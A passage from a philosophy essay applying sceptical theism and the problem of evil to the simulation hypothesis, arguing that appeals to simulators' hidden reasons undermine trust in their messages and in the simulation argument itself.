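Michael Bergmann makes a related point about samples. If the only kind of hot pepper you have grown doesn't flower in early spring, you can't conclude that no hot pepper does. Likewise, he says, we have no good reason to think that the goods and evils we know of, or the connections we know of between them, are representative of all there are. They may be representative, but in his view we can't tell.

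If a simulator thinks in concepts we lack, or can follow the effects of an earthquake for ten thousand years, we would probably not see its reasons for allowing the earthquake even if they were excellent. Our failure to see them is therefore weak evidence that it has none. This is a serious objection to any confident claim that simulators must be cruel or callous.

But the evidence still counts, even if it is weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Wykstra later called his early claim that evil provides no evidence for atheism "reckless", and accepted that evil is some evidence for atheism, though not enough to justify believing it. There may also be a limit to how strong this kind of evidence can get, because each new disaster rules out makers who would have prevented it, but not makers with hidden reasons. In the example, about 73% of the caring makers not yet ruled out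 have a special constraint or plan, so another disaster of the same sort would count against caring makers much less.

Sceptical theists also compare God with a chess grandmaster, whose moves may look pointless to a novice. The novice trusts a strange move because he knows the grandmaster is playing to win, just as we trust Deep Blue's queen sacrifice. Similarly, we trust the infant's parents because we know from experience that most parents love their children. Theists may think they have independent grounds for believing that God is good, but people in a simulation don't know what their maker wants, so they have no reason to think its strange actions are good for them.

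### The cost of this defence

Rowe also replied that loving parents who must put a child through a painful operation will hold the child's hand and try to explain. If God had good reasons for our suffering, God would presumably tell us what they were, or at least comfort us. A simulator could easily do this, for example by writing a message in the sky over the threatened city. Sceptical theists answer that God may also have unseen reasons for staying silent.

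Someone who gives this answer has to accept that God may have unseen reasons for lying. Suppose a message does appear and promises that nobody will be hurt. If we can't tell which acts a good simulator would have reason to do, we can't rule out that it is deceiving us for some good we know nothing about. We wouldn't be entitled to believe the message even if we were certain the simulator was good. Critics make the same objection about the afterlife, which many religious people believe in only because they think God has revealed it.

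Bergmann and others reply that we can know things about the world without first proving that God isn't deceiving us. For example, we might be entitled to trust our eyes until something gives us reason not to. This may be enough to justify beliefs about tables and earthquakes, but it helps much less with a simulator's promises, because we would have no other way to check what it intends.

If we live in a simulation, it is harder to justify trusting even our ordinary beliefs and memories. Chalmers holds that most of our beliefs would still be true in a typical simulation, where tables and chairs would really exist but be made of computation. Godfrey-Smith accepts that one can hold this view, but asks why we should trust memories controlled by hidden agents with unknown motives. Bostrom mentions the "farfetched" possibility that nobody has ever suffered and that all our memories of suffering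 are false, but notes that you can take this seriously only when you aren't suffering.

Another objection is that if an earthquake may serve some great hidden good, the people in the city might wonder whether to pull their neighbours out of the rubble. Some sceptical theists answer that the good may come from God's permitting the harm and not from the harm itself. A parent may let a child decide whether to do her homework so that she learns responsibility, without wanting her to fail. On this view, the people in the city can rescue their neighbours without preventing the good.

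### The same cost for alien minds

People who say that simulators are too alien for us to predict their motives or choices face the same problem. In the example, they may want to raise the chance of a world like ours under caring makers from 5% to 40%, because such makers might have reasons we can't see. But cruel makers might have hidden reasons too, such as a plan that requires people to be happy for now. If a world like ours has a 40% chance under all three hypotheses, each hypothesis stays at one third, whatever we learn about pleasure and pain.

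They couldn't trust a friendly simulator either, even if it rescued the city and announced that it loved the inhabitants.

Anyone who thinks we can know nothing about the motives of very advanced minds also can't use the main argument for believing in simulators. To conclude that we probably live in a simulation, we need some reason to think that f_I, the fraction of posthuman civilisations interested in running ancestor-simulations, isn't close to zero. That is a claim about those motives, so they have no basis for making it.

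On a more moderate view, simulators would be strange in many ways but would probably still want knowledge and have limited computing power. This view avoids the problem and gives some basis for estimating f_I. But anyone who claims to know that much about simulators can also form a rough idea of what caring ones with such limits would do, so the suffering in our world would be some evidence about whether they care.
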